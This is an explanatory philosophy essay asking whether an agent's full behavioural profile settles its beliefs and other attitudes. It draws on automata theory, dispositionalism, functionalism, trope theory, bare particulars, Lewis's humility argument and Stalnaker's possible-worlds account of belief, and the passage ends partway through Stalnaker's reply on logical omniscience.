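# Can behaviour settle which mental states an agent has?

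## What it means for behaviour to settle a mental state

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether behaviour settles an agent's beliefs, desires and similar states. People judge one another's minds by what they do and say. If a neighbour boards up her windows and buys tinned food, she presumably expects a storm. Some philosophers hold that this expectation consists in her readiness to act in such ways, so a complete account of what she would do in every situation would fully describe it. Others hold that the expectation is an inner state that causes her actions, and that another person could act exactly as she would in every situation yet believe something else. The same disagreement arises over animals, imagined aliens and computer programs.

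### Attitudes, dispositions and profiles

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something true or false that a sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the form of reports of such states as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that gives the proposition. For example, Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts, fears or believes it. These attitudes have the same content, which is what they are about and represent as being so. Attitudes also differ in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls direction of fit. A belief is true if it matches the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it.

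People aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment, but they still hold them. Even someone asleep believes that snow is white. This makes it natural to think of beliefs as dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. Salt in a sealed jar, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. Philosophers once took "the glass is fragile" to mean that the glass would break if something struck it. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* cites a counterexample in which a sorcerer would give a fragile glass a protective coating the instant anything was about to hit it. The glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck.

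An agent's behavioural profile consists of exactly those "would" statements, covering everything the agent would do or say in response to every possible course of inputs. Two agents with the same profile are behaviourally indistinguishable. The sorcerer's glass shows that the same profile need not mean the same dispositions, since the guarded glass and a sturdy one would both survive every blow.

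### Three grades of sameness

Two agents have the same observed behaviour if they have acted alike so far. They have the same profile if they would act alike given any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never happen. They have the same internal organisation if their inner states also correspond one to one and follow one another in the same order.

Automata theory, which studies idealised machines, has exact versions of these ideas. An automaton has a finite set of states, a rule that gives the next state for each input, and an output for each state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov 1996) defines an automaton's total response as the function that takes a starting state and any finite string of inputs and returns the string of outputs. This function is a simple behavioural profile. In the paper's terms, one machine behaviourally simulates another when it can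 reproduce the other's total responses. Strong simulation also requires that each state of the imitated machine have a counterpart in the imitator, and that every input lead from counterparts to counterparts. Several states may share one counterpart. If the states correspond one to one, with none left over in either machine, the machines are isomorphic, which is the exact version of having the same internal organisation.

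Observing an agent's behaviour for longer does not always reveal its full profile. Edward Moore introduced *Gedanken* experiments on automata, and the University of Auckland text *Inexhaustible uncertainty* sets out his main theorem. There is an automaton in which any two states respond differently to some string of inputs, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Each input moves the machine to a new state, so running one test removes the chance to run another from the same starting state. Similarly, an agent lives through only one sequence of inputs, and a person who has been asked a surprise question can't be surprised by it again.

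The three grades above are enough to state the dispute about attitudes, but finer gradings are possible. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system, from its behaviour up to its relations with its environment, to ask which of them matters for consciousness.

### The claim, and what would refute it

The claim under test is that any two agents with the same behavioural profile have the same attitudes. A counterexample would be two agents whose profiles match completely, one of whom has an attitude that the other lacks. These agents can be imaginary, because the claim covers all possible agents.

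Many familiar cases of hidden belief do not meet this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a president's sycophant, who acts as if she thought him good and wise but believes the opposite. Her case refutes the idea that believing something is just acting a certain way now. But she would presumably talk differently once he had lost power, or to a friend she trusted, and a sincere admirer would not. Since their behavioural profiles differ, the case is not a counterexample to the claim that behaviour settles belief. It would be one only if no circumstances could bring out the difference.

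Total paralysis is a harder case for the claim. Two patients who cannot move will respond to every input in the same way, by doing nothing, even if one believes that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. A defender of the claim can answer that the inputs might include a cure, after which the patients would speak. But if cures count as inputs, surgical rewiring of the brain might count too, and with enough tampering almost any inner difference would show up in some response. The claim would then be close to trivial. A version worth arguing about covers only agents that are able to act, and counts as inputs only what reaches them through their senses.

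The claim is about what attitudes consist in, not what counts as good evidence for them, which is much less disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dispositionalists and their opponents both take patterns of behaviour as evidence of belief. They disagree about whether, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disposition to act as though P were so is "tantamount to believing P" or "merely an outward sign of belief". Similarly, a high temperature is good evidence of infection, but an infection does not consist in a high temperature. So neither the reliability of behaviour as a guide to belief nor an occasional misleading performance can show whether the claim is true.

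Underdetermination differs from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a question when it fits several hypotheses, one of which may still be true. Moore's machine is an example, since it started in one particular state whether or not anyone can find out which. A question is indeterminate when no fact makes one of the fitting hypotheses the true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that several incompatible ways of assigning beliefs to a person may be equally good, with no fact about which is correct. If an agent's whole profile fitted two assignments and only one were true, there would be a truth about its mind that its behaviour did not settle. If there were no fact about which assignment was correct, there would be no such truth, and the claim would stand.

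### A counter that shows only odd or even

A simple device that counts ticks modulo 4 illustrates the question. It has four internal states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and starts in state 0. Each tick moves it to the next state, and from 3 it returns to 0. Its only output is a display, which reads "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

Suppose one copy of the device has received one tick and is in state 1, while another has received three and is in state 3. Both displays read "odd". After n more ticks, the copies are in states 1 + n and 3 + n (modulo 4). These numbers always differ by two, so they are both odd or both even, and the displays always agree. Calude and colleagues call two states equivalent when the machine gives the same responses from either state to every string of inputs. States 1 and 3 are therefore equivalent, as are states 0 and 2.

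Merging equivalent states yields the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and Calude and colleagues prove that this machine is unique except for the names of its states. Here it is a toggle with two states, "odd" and "even", which flips at every tick. The toggle and the counter have the same profile but different internal organisation. The toggle strongly simulates the counter, since every tick preserves the pairing of "even" with 0 and 2 and of "odd" with 1 and 3. But two states cannot correspond one to one with four, and the counter does not strongly simulate the toggle, because the toggle returns to its starting state after two ticks and the counter only after four.

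The difference between states 1 and 3 might deserve a mental description, for instance that one copy has registered one tick and the other three. The reason in favour is that a copy in state 3 has received three ticks, or seven, or eleven, and never just one, so the state carries information about the past. An engineer could open the case and use that information by wiring a lamp to state 3. The reason against is that nothing in the device as it stands uses the difference, and the toggle does everything the counter does without it.

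Someone who has silently counted to three can answer the question "one or three?", but the counter has no output that could serve as an answer. The human equivalent would be a difference in attitude that no question could reveal. Whether the counter contains even a crude model of such a difference depends on what one takes attitudes to be.

### Five theories of what attitudes are

Logical behaviourism, which Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap championed in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that statements about the mind are equivalent in meaning to statements about behavioural dispositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed, all things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw". If the behaviourists read dispositions as plain statements about what a person would do, as they usually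 did, the claim under test is true by definition.

Dispositionalists give up the promise of translation but keep the idea that believing something means having certain dispositions. If only dispositions to outward behaviour count, an agent's behavioural profile settles what it believes, at least where nothing like the sorcerer's coating keeps a disposition out of the profile. On that view, a belief that made no difference to behaviour would not be a distinct belief. Gilbert Ryle and, more recently, Eric Schwitzgebel also count dispositions to think and feel, such as a disposition to feel surprise as well as to show it. Two agents could then have the same behavioural profile but different beliefs.

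Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states. For belief, *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) lists what typically causes it, what actions it typically causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. These interactions are internal, so behaviour can fail to settle which mental state an agent has. Ned Block's objection to behaviourism relies on this possibility, since the same answers may come from very different processing. A functionalist can tell the counter from the toggle because the counter has four linked states and the toggle has two. States 1 and 3 of the counter are harder to tell apart. If 1 is swapped with 3 and 0 with 2 throughout, every transition and display stays the same. The two states have different causal roles only because the device starts at 0.

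Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation with that content that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves perfectly normally. If Rudolfo could do all this without the right representations inside him, he would lack beliefs that his human double has, and behaviour would not settle what an agent believes. Representationalism does not by itself imply that the counter has beliefs, though. On Fred Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so the counter might well represent a count of three. But Dretske denies that even bacteria that steer by internal magnets have beliefs, because they lack associative learning and an integrated set of representations.

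Interpretivists, of whom Dennett and Davidson are the best known, hold that an agent has the attitudes that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Agents with the same behavioural profile support the same interpretations, so on this view behaviour settles their attitudes, though those attitudes are indeterminate when several interpretations tie for best. An interpreter who ascribed a count of three to the counter could predict nothing more than one who ascribed only "odd".

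### Why single attitudes have no behaviour of their own

All five theories have to allow for a point that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both made in 1957. What a belief makes an agent do depends on what else the agent believes and wants, so no single way of behaving goes with the belief that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gene, who believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella and raincoat at home because he enjoys getting wet. Even someone who hates the rain will take an umbrella only if he remembers where it is and thinks it will keep him dry.

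Speech is no exception. People who believe something will generally say so when asked, but only if they want to be candid and understand the question. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm adds a difficulty about the words themselves. Carnap had suggested, in effect, that the condition a word expresses for a speaker is whatever an object must satisfy for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose that Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and says "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox satisfies the condition for Karl's word "Hund", which is plainly wrong. The obvious fix is to say that the word expresses the condition Karl *believes* the object satisfies, but then the definition relies on belief, which it was meant to help explain.

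Philosophers usually consider logical behaviourism a failure because of this circularity. Functionalists avoid it by defining a group of mental states together, a method David Lewis introduced in 1972. Instead of defining pain in terms of belief and desire, they say that there are three internal states, x₁, x₂ and x₃, such that bodily damage tends to cause x₁, and x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning as well as x₂ and x₃. An agent is in pain if it has three such states and is in x₁. This definition contains no mental words. Schlosser argues that behaviourists may use the same method, provided they let the variables stand for the inner causal bases of behavioural dispositions. But agents with the same profile may have quite different inner bases, so a behaviourist who accepts this solution can no longer assume that they share all their attitudes.

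The Chisholm–Geach point does not refute the claim under test, because the claim compares whole agents rather than pairing single beliefs with single pieces of behaviour. The point does affect how one might build a counterexample. One could change several attitudes at once so that their effects cancel. Gene leaves his umbrella at home, and so does a man who hates rain and expects sunshine. But those two would still answer differently when asked about the weather, unless they also differed in their wish to tell the truth, and their differences would have to keep cancelling in this way across the entire profile. Alternatively, one could keep everything else fixed and look for an inert attitude, one whose presence or absence would leave the profile unchanged. This is also a severe condition, because inputs can alter what an agent wants. The attitude would have to make no difference to behaviour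 under any desire the agent might come to have, including a sudden desire to talk about it.

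## Knowledge of bare particulars and tropes

Metaphysical beliefs are natural candidates for attitudes that don't affect behaviour. Metaphysicians disagree about what ordinary objects ultimately consist of, but they all expect an apple to look, taste and fall in the same way. Someone who changes sides will presumably go on shopping and cooking as before. If she has nonetheless come to believe something new, her behaviour might not settle what she believes.

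### What bare particulars and tropes are

Two discs could be exactly the same colour, size and shape. In *Bare Particulars*, Allaire (1963) argues that any account of what the discs are must explain both how they are the same and how they are two discs rather than one.

If each disc were only a bundle of universals, which are properties that many objects can have at once, the same redness and roundness would be present in both. This would explain why the discs match, but the two bundles would have exactly the same members, so nothing would make them two. Allaire therefore adds to each disc a bare particular, an individual that has the redness and the roundness but is neither of them. The discs are two because each has a different bare particular.

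Sider (2006), in a paper also called *Bare Particulars*, considers what remains of an object once all its universals are removed. On the bundle theory, nothing remains. On the rival substratum theory, what remains is something Sider calls a thin particular. Philosophers have long complained that this remainder is mysterious. John Locke admitted that we have no clear idea of what supports an object's qualities, in a passage that opens *Particulars in Particular Clothing* (Simons 1994). Sider thinks the complaint is mostly confused. The thin particular of a red apple is itself red, because on this theory being red just is instantiating the universal redness. It is bare only in the sense that redness is not a part of it. Sider also sees nothing absurd in a particular with no intrinsic properties. He suggests that points of spacetime may be like this, since physics requires them to stand in certain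 relations but requires almost no intrinsic properties of them.

Trope theory explains the discs differently. On the classical theory of Donald C. Williams, which Fisher sets out in *Instantiation in Trope Theory*, a button's blueness is a trope, a particular thing just as the button is. A second button of exactly the same shade has a separate blueness that perfectly resembles the first. An ordinary object is a sum of tropes that occur together, and saying that both buttons have the same colour means that their colour tropes resemble each other.

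Allaire rejects this theory because it leaves the discs with nothing in common. Trope theorists answer, as Simons explains, that perfect resemblance follows from what the tropes are like in themselves and needs no further explanation. Hochberg writes in *Relations, Properties and Particulars* that tropes appeal partly because they seem to let one do without both universals and bare particulars. But one can believe in both tropes and a bearer, and Simons gives C. B. Martin as a contemporary example.

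All these philosophers accept that the discs are red and round. *Properties as Truthmakers* (Daly 2000) describes a similar disagreement among philosophers who think that something in the world makes each truth true. Some say that universals help to make it true that an apple is red, and others say that the apple's own particular redness does. People rarely have to choose between these views in everyday speech. Simons says he can't think of any proper name for a trope, and explains that people mostly use tropes just to recognise the objects that interest them.

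### Three cases and an argument

Suppose Ada and Ben are looking at the same apple. Ada takes its redness to be a trope, which no other apple could share. Ben takes it to be a universal, present in every apple of exactly that shade. Both pick the ripe apples, leave the green ones, and can match the colour on a paint chart.

In a second case, Cora grasps that the apple has a bare bearer of its properties, while Dan has never had the thought. Dan can count apples just as well as she can, even if he has no theory of what makes two apples distinct.

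In the third case, two perfectly matching apples exchange bare particulars overnight, while every quality stays where it was. In the morning the apples look, weigh and taste the same as before. Allaire imagines a similar case in which he shows someone the two discs, takes them away and shows her two discs again. She can tell only that these discs have all the properties the earlier ones had, not which disc is which or even whether they are the same two.

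One can also imagine the two rednesses changing places, but this requires two further assumptions. The first is that the rednesses can be exactly similar and still be two. Istvan (2011), in *Concerning the Possibility of Exactly Similar Tropes*, argues that this is impossible if anything explains why a trope is a particular, whether its history, its effects or its bearer. Removing whatever is supposed to distinguish the two rednesses leaves only one nature, and if the explanation lies within the natures themselves, they are not exactly similar. The argument doesn't apply to trope theorists who treat particularity as a brute fact, though Istvan doubts that position too. The second assumption is that the rednesses can change owners. If this redness is the one it is because it belongs to this apple, it could not have belonged to another. The exchange of bare particulars needs neither assumption,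 so it is the safer example.

An argument against the claim that behaviour settles attitudes can be built from these cases:

1. People can know or believe propositions about tropes and bare particulars.
2. Two agents can differ over such a proposition while sharing every attitude that guides action.
3. No situation would then make the two agents act differently.
4. Therefore two agents can have the same behavioural profile but different attitudes.

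This reconstruction draws on Allaire, Sider and the trope theorists, who were arguing about what objects consist of, not what behaviour reveals.

### How anyone could know about them

If exchanging two apples' bare particulars changes nothing that anyone could observe, it is hard to see how anyone could know which apple has which.

David Lewis gave a general form of this worry in *Ramseyan Humility* (2008). Physics identifies fundamental properties by their roles in the laws of nature. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of physics is a theory T about two properties, P and Q, where P makes bodies repel one another and Q makes them attract. Replacing the names of the properties with variables, as Lewis did with the names of mental states, gives the statement that there are two properties, x₁ and x₂, such that T(x₁, x₂). This statement alone implies everything T predicts about observations.

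In a world where P and Q have swapped roles, P makes bodies attract and Q makes them repel. T(Q, P) is true there, so the statement with variables is true as well. Every instrument gives the same readings as in our world. Observation can therefore show that some property fills each role, but not which one. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, takes the core of the thesis to be that our evidence can never rule out worlds that differ from ours only by a swap of fundamental properties.

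The step from evidence to ignorance is open to dispute. *Three Arguments For Humility* points out that it assumes empirical knowledge requires evidence. Ann Whittle objects that Lewis asks too much of someone who claims to know which property fills a role. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that his demanding standard captures at least one legitimate sense of identifying a property. In *Humility and constraints on O-language*, Leuenberger finds Lewis's arguments unconvincing whatever one thinks about knowledge or the nature of properties. He objects to the arguments' assumptions about "O-language", Lewis's term for all our language apart from the theory's names for fundamental properties.

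Even if Lewis is right, his argument implies only that nobody can know *which* bare particular an apple has. It leaves open whether we can know *that* the apple has one, just as we can know that something fills the role of mass without knowing what does. Sider also sees little problem with knowing thin particulars, since we can know which universals a thin particular instantiates, and so what it is like. He asks in what other sense we ought to know it.

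Whether apples have bare particulars as bearers of their properties at all is a different question. On Allaire's account, there would not be two discs without two individuals, and two discs weigh twice as much as one. The number of individuals therefore makes an observable difference on his account, although which individuals they are does not. This is still not an experimental test, because a trope theorist also expects two discs and explains the number by saying that each disc has its own tropes. The evidence does not settle which theory is right, so anyone choosing between them has to consider which explains more or assumes less.

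Allaire hoped for something more direct. Gustav Bergmann had claimed that a person who sees a red spot is presented with two things, a particular and its colour. Bertrand Russell had objected that such a particular would be unknowable. Allaire replies that to know a thing can mean either to be acquainted with it, or directly aware of it, or to be able to recognise it again. Bare particulars are unknowable in the second sense, as the viewer of the discs discovers, and in *Ontology and Acquaintance* Allaire defines "bare" this way. But he thinks we are acquainted with them, because we see the two discs as two. Bergmann admitted that much of his own conviction came from argument rather than from looking.

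Appealing to acquaintance would not save the argument about behaviour, however. Russell distinguished knowledge of things from knowledge of truths, and Duncan (2018) defends the distinction in *Knowledge of things*. A diner who looks round a restaurant may know of the eight tables, because she is aware of them, without knowing that there are eight. If apples do have tropes, Ada and Ben are presumably both aware of this apple's redness, even though Ben denies that it is a trope. They differ only in what they believe about it. Similarly, if Allaire is right, Dan is acquainted with the apple's bare particular without believing anything about it.

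### An inert fact is not an inert belief

The argument needs only belief, and people can believe things they cannot know. Sider and Ben may both be wrong about what apples consist of, but each still has a view. So the doubt about knowledge does not undermine the first premise, at least for general claims such as that objects have bare bearers.

It is less secure for claims about which particular is which. Lewis appeals to principles about meaning as well as a lack of evidence, and some philosophers read him as arguing that we cannot even grasp the proposition that this property rather than that one fills a role. If the same held for bare particulars, nobody could believe that this apple has one rather than the other, so no two people could disagree about it.

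A fact is inert if it makes no difference to anything that anyone could observe, and a belief is inert if holding it makes no difference to what the believer would do. These two kinds of inertness are easy to confuse when considering the exchange of bare particulars, but a belief about an inert fact need not be inert. Suppose a widower comes to believe that a demon has exchanged the bare particular of his wedding ring with that of a matching ring in a shop. Although such an exchange would leave no trace, he may well buy the other ring if he wants the very object that his wife gave him.

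Dasgupta (2009) compares primitive individuals, which figure in the most basic facts about the world, with absolute velocity in physics. Absolute velocity is a body's speed and direction through space itself, rather than relative to other bodies. If everything in the universe moved a little faster in the same direction, all relative motions would stay the same, and no instrument could register the change. Swapping individuals while keeping the same pattern of qualities would be equally undetectable. Turner summarises the reasoning in *Can We Do without Fundamental Individuals?*, writing that scientists since Newton have cared about the qualities of individuals but not about which individuals have them. Dasgupta concludes that we should do without primitive individuals. If he is right, there is no fact about which bare particular an apple has, so the question is indeterminate rather than merely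 unanswerable.

But whether or not absolute velocity exists, Newton believed in absolute space and argued for it in print. So the fact that an exchange would be undetectable doesn't support the premise that beliefs about tropes and bare particulars make no difference to action, and that premise needs a separate defence.

### What the believer in tropes would say

The simplest objection is that Ada and Ben would not act alike in every situation. If someone asks whether two matching apples share a single redness, Ben says yes and Ada says no. Speech is part of an agent's behavioural profile, so their profiles differ. Cora's and Dan's profiles also differ, because Cora can explain what a bare particular is, while Dan has to ask.

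Ben could learn to say "redness is a trope" without believing it, and Dan could learn to say "the apple has a bare bearer" without understanding it. A defender of the argument may point this out in reply, but it shows only that two people can give the same answer to one question. Further questions would soon expose someone who was merely repeating a phrase.

For instance, someone could ask how many rednesses there are in a bowl of five perfectly matching apples. The answer is five if redness is a trope and one if it is a universal. They could also ask what happens to one apple's redness when somebody eats that apple. Ada should say that it is gone, whereas Ben can say that it is still there in the other four. Simons gives the example of a sheet of paper that bends without warming up. Trope theorists usually say that one shape trope has replaced another while the temperature trope has stayed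 the same. Someone who had only memorised the slogan could not work this out.

Views about properties also have consequences in the philosophy of mind. Schneider (2011), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, asks whether each instance of a mental property could be an instance of a physical property, even though the two properties differ in kind. She argues that this is incoherent if properties are universals, because each instance has the nature of its own kind. If properties are tropes, the identity is possible, but mental kinds are then only a way of sorting physical tropes. Sincere believers in tropes may never have considered this argument, and some may reject it, but they can follow it and see why their view of properties matters to it, whereas someone who has only memorised a sentence cannot.

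Questions about bare particulars can be just as revealing. A person who has only picked up the phrase will probably say that the bare particular of a red apple isn't red, because it is bare. Sider says it is red, and can explain why. Other people who believe in bare particulars may answer differently, but they should also be able to explain their answer and say what would follow if they were wrong.

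The defender can always imagine a better mimic. Suppose Dan has memorised Cora's answers to a thousand questions. He would be exposed by a question he hadn't memorised, so a better mimic must answer new questions, draw inferences, notice slips and concede to good objections exactly as Cora would. Since the claim concerns the whole profile, he must do this for every possible series of questions. The two speakers then have the same profile, and the defender adds that only one of them understands what the words mean.

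Nothing in the case supports this addition. The case began with a person whose answers would show that he lacked understanding, and then removed every such sign. The claim that he still lacks understanding is an assumption, though it might be correct. A representationalist could say that the mimic lacks the right internal representations, while a philosopher in the tradition of Charles Peirce or Michael Dummett might say that there is nothing further for him to lack. But this dispute no longer involves tropes or bare particulars, since one could equally assume that a speaker who answers every question about the weather perfectly has no beliefs about rain. The argument was meant to work because its subject matter makes no difference to action, but the subject matter adds nothing if the argument has to assume that perfect performance can come without understanding.

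One could also try to keep the profiles the same by making Ben a lifelong liar who believes in universals but always talks like a believer in tropes. If anything would make him drop the pretence, his profile differs from Ada's, just as the president's sycophant differs from a sincere admirer. If nothing would, the answer to what makes it true that he believes in universals again depends on a theory of belief rather than on anything special about redness.

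Names for bare particulars raise a different difficulty. Imagine two people who are exactly alike, each facing an apple exactly like the other's. Each says, "I'll call the bearer of this apple's properties Alf." They then say the same things about Alf in every situation, but their apples have different bare particulars, so their thoughts seem to be about different things. If the object a thought is about belongs to its content, the two people have different beliefs despite having the same profile. This may be a counterexample, but it would work just as well if each person had named a coin, because it depends on what fixes the reference of a name, not on whether objects have bare bearers.

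### Silent action, whole lives and whole profiles

The argument is stronger if it leaves out speech. Ada and Ben want tasty fruit, comfortable chairs and money in the bank, and their theories of properties have the same implications for how to get them. With desires like these, they would act the same way in every situation in which they did not speak.

Even this depends on what they want. Suppose Ada and Ben each want to own as many rednesses as possible, and each is offered a second apple that perfectly matches the one they have. Ada buys it because she thinks it has a redness of its own. Ben doesn't, because he thinks the apple he owns already has the only redness of that shade. Their beliefs lead them to act differently without saying anything. The desire is absurd, but a truly inert attitude would make no difference even then. So beliefs about tropes are inert in silent action only for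 agents whose desires concern things on which the rival theories agree, such as taste or price.

Creatures that cannot speak do not make much better counterexamples. A dog that fetches red balls will never show whether it takes their redness to be a trope or a universal, but that is no reason to think it has a view on the matter. To use the dog as a counterexample, one would need a reason to say that it believes in tropes while another dog, which would behave in all the same ways, believes in universals, and the way dogs treat red balls provides no such reason.

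The argument is stronger when it concerns what people actually do, including what they say, rather than what they would do. Most people never hear the word "trope" used in this sense. Ada and Ben might each have worked out a view privately and never mentioned it, and a complete film of their lives might show no difference in their behaviour. Their profiles would still differ, because they would have answered a question about their views differently.

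The argument from tropes and bare particulars fails when applied to an agent's whole behavioural profile. It can be repaired by assuming that someone could speak perfectly about these things without grasping them, or by appealing to names whose reference depends on the speaker's surroundings, but both repairs work equally well for beliefs about rain or coins.

### Why knowledge is different from belief

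The argument is more likely to succeed if it is about knowledge. Duncan notes that knowledge requires a justified, true belief. Whether a belief is true can depend on facts outside the agent, which a behavioural profile does not include. This reason does not depend on bare particulars.

Suppose two people each watch a friend put a coin in a box and close the lid. A conjuror then secretly removes one of the coins. Both people still believe that there is a coin in their box, and we can suppose that they have exactly the same profile. They would react differently on opening their boxes, but only because they would see different things. If both were shown the same empty box, they would be equally surprised. Yet only the person whose coin is still there knows that there is a coin in the box. Their profiles therefore don't settle which of them knows, even though a coin is plainly observable.

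Two people with the same profile may also differ in whether their beliefs are justified. Suppose one person works through a long proof and remembers doing so. Another acquires the same belief, the same ability to recite the proof and a false memory of having checked it, all from a blow to the head. Both would now give the same reasons and meet the same objections. Philosophers who think that justification depends on how a belief came about will say that only the first person knows the theorem, while those who think that it depends only on the reasons a person now has may say that both do. On the first view, behaviour does not settle whether a person has knowledge, even when the belief is true. The claim that behaviour settles attitudes can therefore be defended only for attitudes like belief, if at all, since these do not by definition depend on whether the agent is right or on how the attitude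 arose.

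## Knowledge of what is possible and necessary

The problem with the argument from tropes was that a strange enough desire, such as a wish to own many rednesses, would make the believer act differently. Truths about possibility and necessity seem to avoid this problem. Examples are that water must be H₂O, that 23 could not have been divisible by 5 and, if it is true, that there could have been nothing at all. On one well-known account of belief, learning such a truth provably changes none of the agent's choices, whatever the agent wants.

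### Belief as a guide to action

Stalnaker (1984) gives the account in *Inquiry* to explain how physical beings can have beliefs and desires without assuming they have sentences in their heads. On his account, someone believes that P if she is disposed to do what would serve her desires, whatever they are, if P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to do what would bring P about if her beliefs were true. Because each definition refers to the other attitude, the account can handle Gene, who leaves his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet. Leaving it there serves his desires if it rains.

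Stalnaker adds a causal condition, that in optimal conditions a person believes that P only if P is true, and because it is true. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. His account is therefore not purely behavioural, but the proof uses only the part about action.

If beliefs guide action by telling possibilities apart, two beliefs that pick out the same possibilities guide action in the same way. Stanley explains in *"Assertion" and Intentionality* that Stalnaker counts any remaining difference as one of form, so two agents may share a belief that they represent in quite different ways. On this view, the content of a belief is just the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which the belief is true.

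### An umbrella and a theorem

Let B be the set of possible worlds compatible with what the agent believes. She believes P if P is true in every world in B. An act's value in a world is how well it would serve her desires there, and she picks the act with the highest average value across B. Learning P removes the worlds where P is false, so her new belief state is B ∩ P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* describes information in the same way, with the example of someone who sees rain outside and excludes every world with fine weather.

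Suppose B contains four equally likely worlds, and it rains in only one. The agent dislikes carrying an umbrella but dislikes getting soaked much more.

| | w₁ (rain) | w₂ (dry) | w₃ (dry) | w₄ (dry) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

She leaves the umbrella at home. If she then sees that it is raining, only w₁ remains. Taking the umbrella is now worth 6 and leaving it is worth 0, so she goes back for it.

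Suppose she learns instead that 23 is prime. This is true in every possible world, so its content is W. Since B is part of W, B ∩ W is just B. No world is ruled out, so the averages stay the same and she still leaves the umbrella at home. Her choice depends only on B and her values, and learning a necessary truth changes neither, so the result holds for any desires and any range of acts, not just those in the table.

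### Why truths about possibility are themselves necessary

The statement that 23 is prime is necessary, but it does not mention possibility or necessity. The proof covers statements that do, such as "there could have been nothing", only if they are necessary too. They are necessary in the system of modal logic called S5, whose characteristic principle is that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. It also follows in S5 that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary.

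"Possibly P" is true in a world if P is true in some world that is possible relative to it. In the simplest models of S5, every world is possible relative to every other, so whether P is possible depends only on whether the set of worlds, W, contains one where P is true. "Possibly P" is therefore true in every world or in none, and so is "necessarily P". For example, if there could have been nothing, then "there could have been nothing" is true in every world in W, and someone who learns it rules out no worlds.

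The step fails in weaker logics. Suppose that w₂ is possible relative to w₁, and w₃ relative to w₂, but w₃ is not possible relative to w₁. If P is true only in w₃, then "possibly P" is true in w₂ and false in w₁. Someone who doesn't know whether w₁ or w₂ is actual can rule out w₁ by learning that P is possible, and she may then choose differently.

Philosophers also disagree about which worlds belong in W. In *Modal Objectivity*, Clarke-Doane (2019) suggests that metaphysical necessity, the kind that water's being H₂O is supposed to have, may not be the strictest kind. If a stricter kind exists, a complete W would include worlds where water is not H₂O, and the proof would cover only truths that are necessary in the stricter sense.

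### Everyone believes every theorem

The proof also implies that the agent believed that 23 is prime before anyone told her, because every necessary truth is true throughout W and therefore throughout B. Speaks (2007) points out in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* that, by the same reasoning, every creature with any beliefs believes that arithmetic is incomplete.

A counterexample to the claim that behaviour settles attitudes needs two agents who differ in some attitude. On Stalnaker's account, believing a necessary truth changes no choice, but everyone believes every necessary truth, so these beliefs cannot supply the counterexample. Anyone who wants to use them must keep Stalnaker's reason for the first claim while denying the second, and both claims follow from treating contents as sets of worlds.

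Speaks derives the more general result that whoever believes P also believes everything that follows necessarily from P, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If Q follows necessarily from P, then P is true in exactly the same worlds as "P and Q", so the two are the same content. Nor can anyone believe a necessary falsehood, because everything follows from one and nobody believes everything. According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, logical omniscience means that every agent knows even the longest tautology, however little memory or time she has to work it out. Stanley notes that there would be only one mathematical truth, which we all know because we know that 0 = 0. It is then hard to explain how deduction can teach anyone anything, which Stalnaker calls the problem of deduction.

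Many philosophers think this refutes the account. Stalnaker grants that it would if sets of worlds were only a technical device for organising our intuitions about belief. But he thinks his account of action gives independent support for sets of worlds, so he looks for another explanation of the examples.

People's behaviour also counts against the account. Suppose someone offers, for £9, a ticket that pays £10 if the twelfth decimal of π is greater than 3. The digit is 9, so the ticket pays in every possible world, and the model implies that anyone who wants money should buy it. Most people would refuse until they had calculated the digit. Six of the ten digits are greater than 3, so before calculating they would value the ticket at about £6. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* uses the same digit as an example of ignorance, along with a customer who miscounts his change and complains to the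 cashier, and a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves. The customer and the chess player act badly because they have failed to work something out. An account that explains belief through action needs to explain these actions too.

### What each way out costs

Stalnaker's main reply is that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is often ignorance about a sentence. Schwarz gives the example of someone who walks around in a T-shirt and knows that it is warm, but says he doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit because he is unsure about the scale. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every world if we keep the meanings of the names fixed. As *Assertion Revisited* explains, someone who doesn't know this may still take seriously a world where one body appears in the evening and another in the morning, and where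 people who used the sentence would say something false. Learning that the sentence is true excludes that world. Similarly, the person offered the ticket may not know which digit the words "the twelfth decimal of π" pick out. Her ignorance is then about a contingent matter, which explains why removing it changes what she does.

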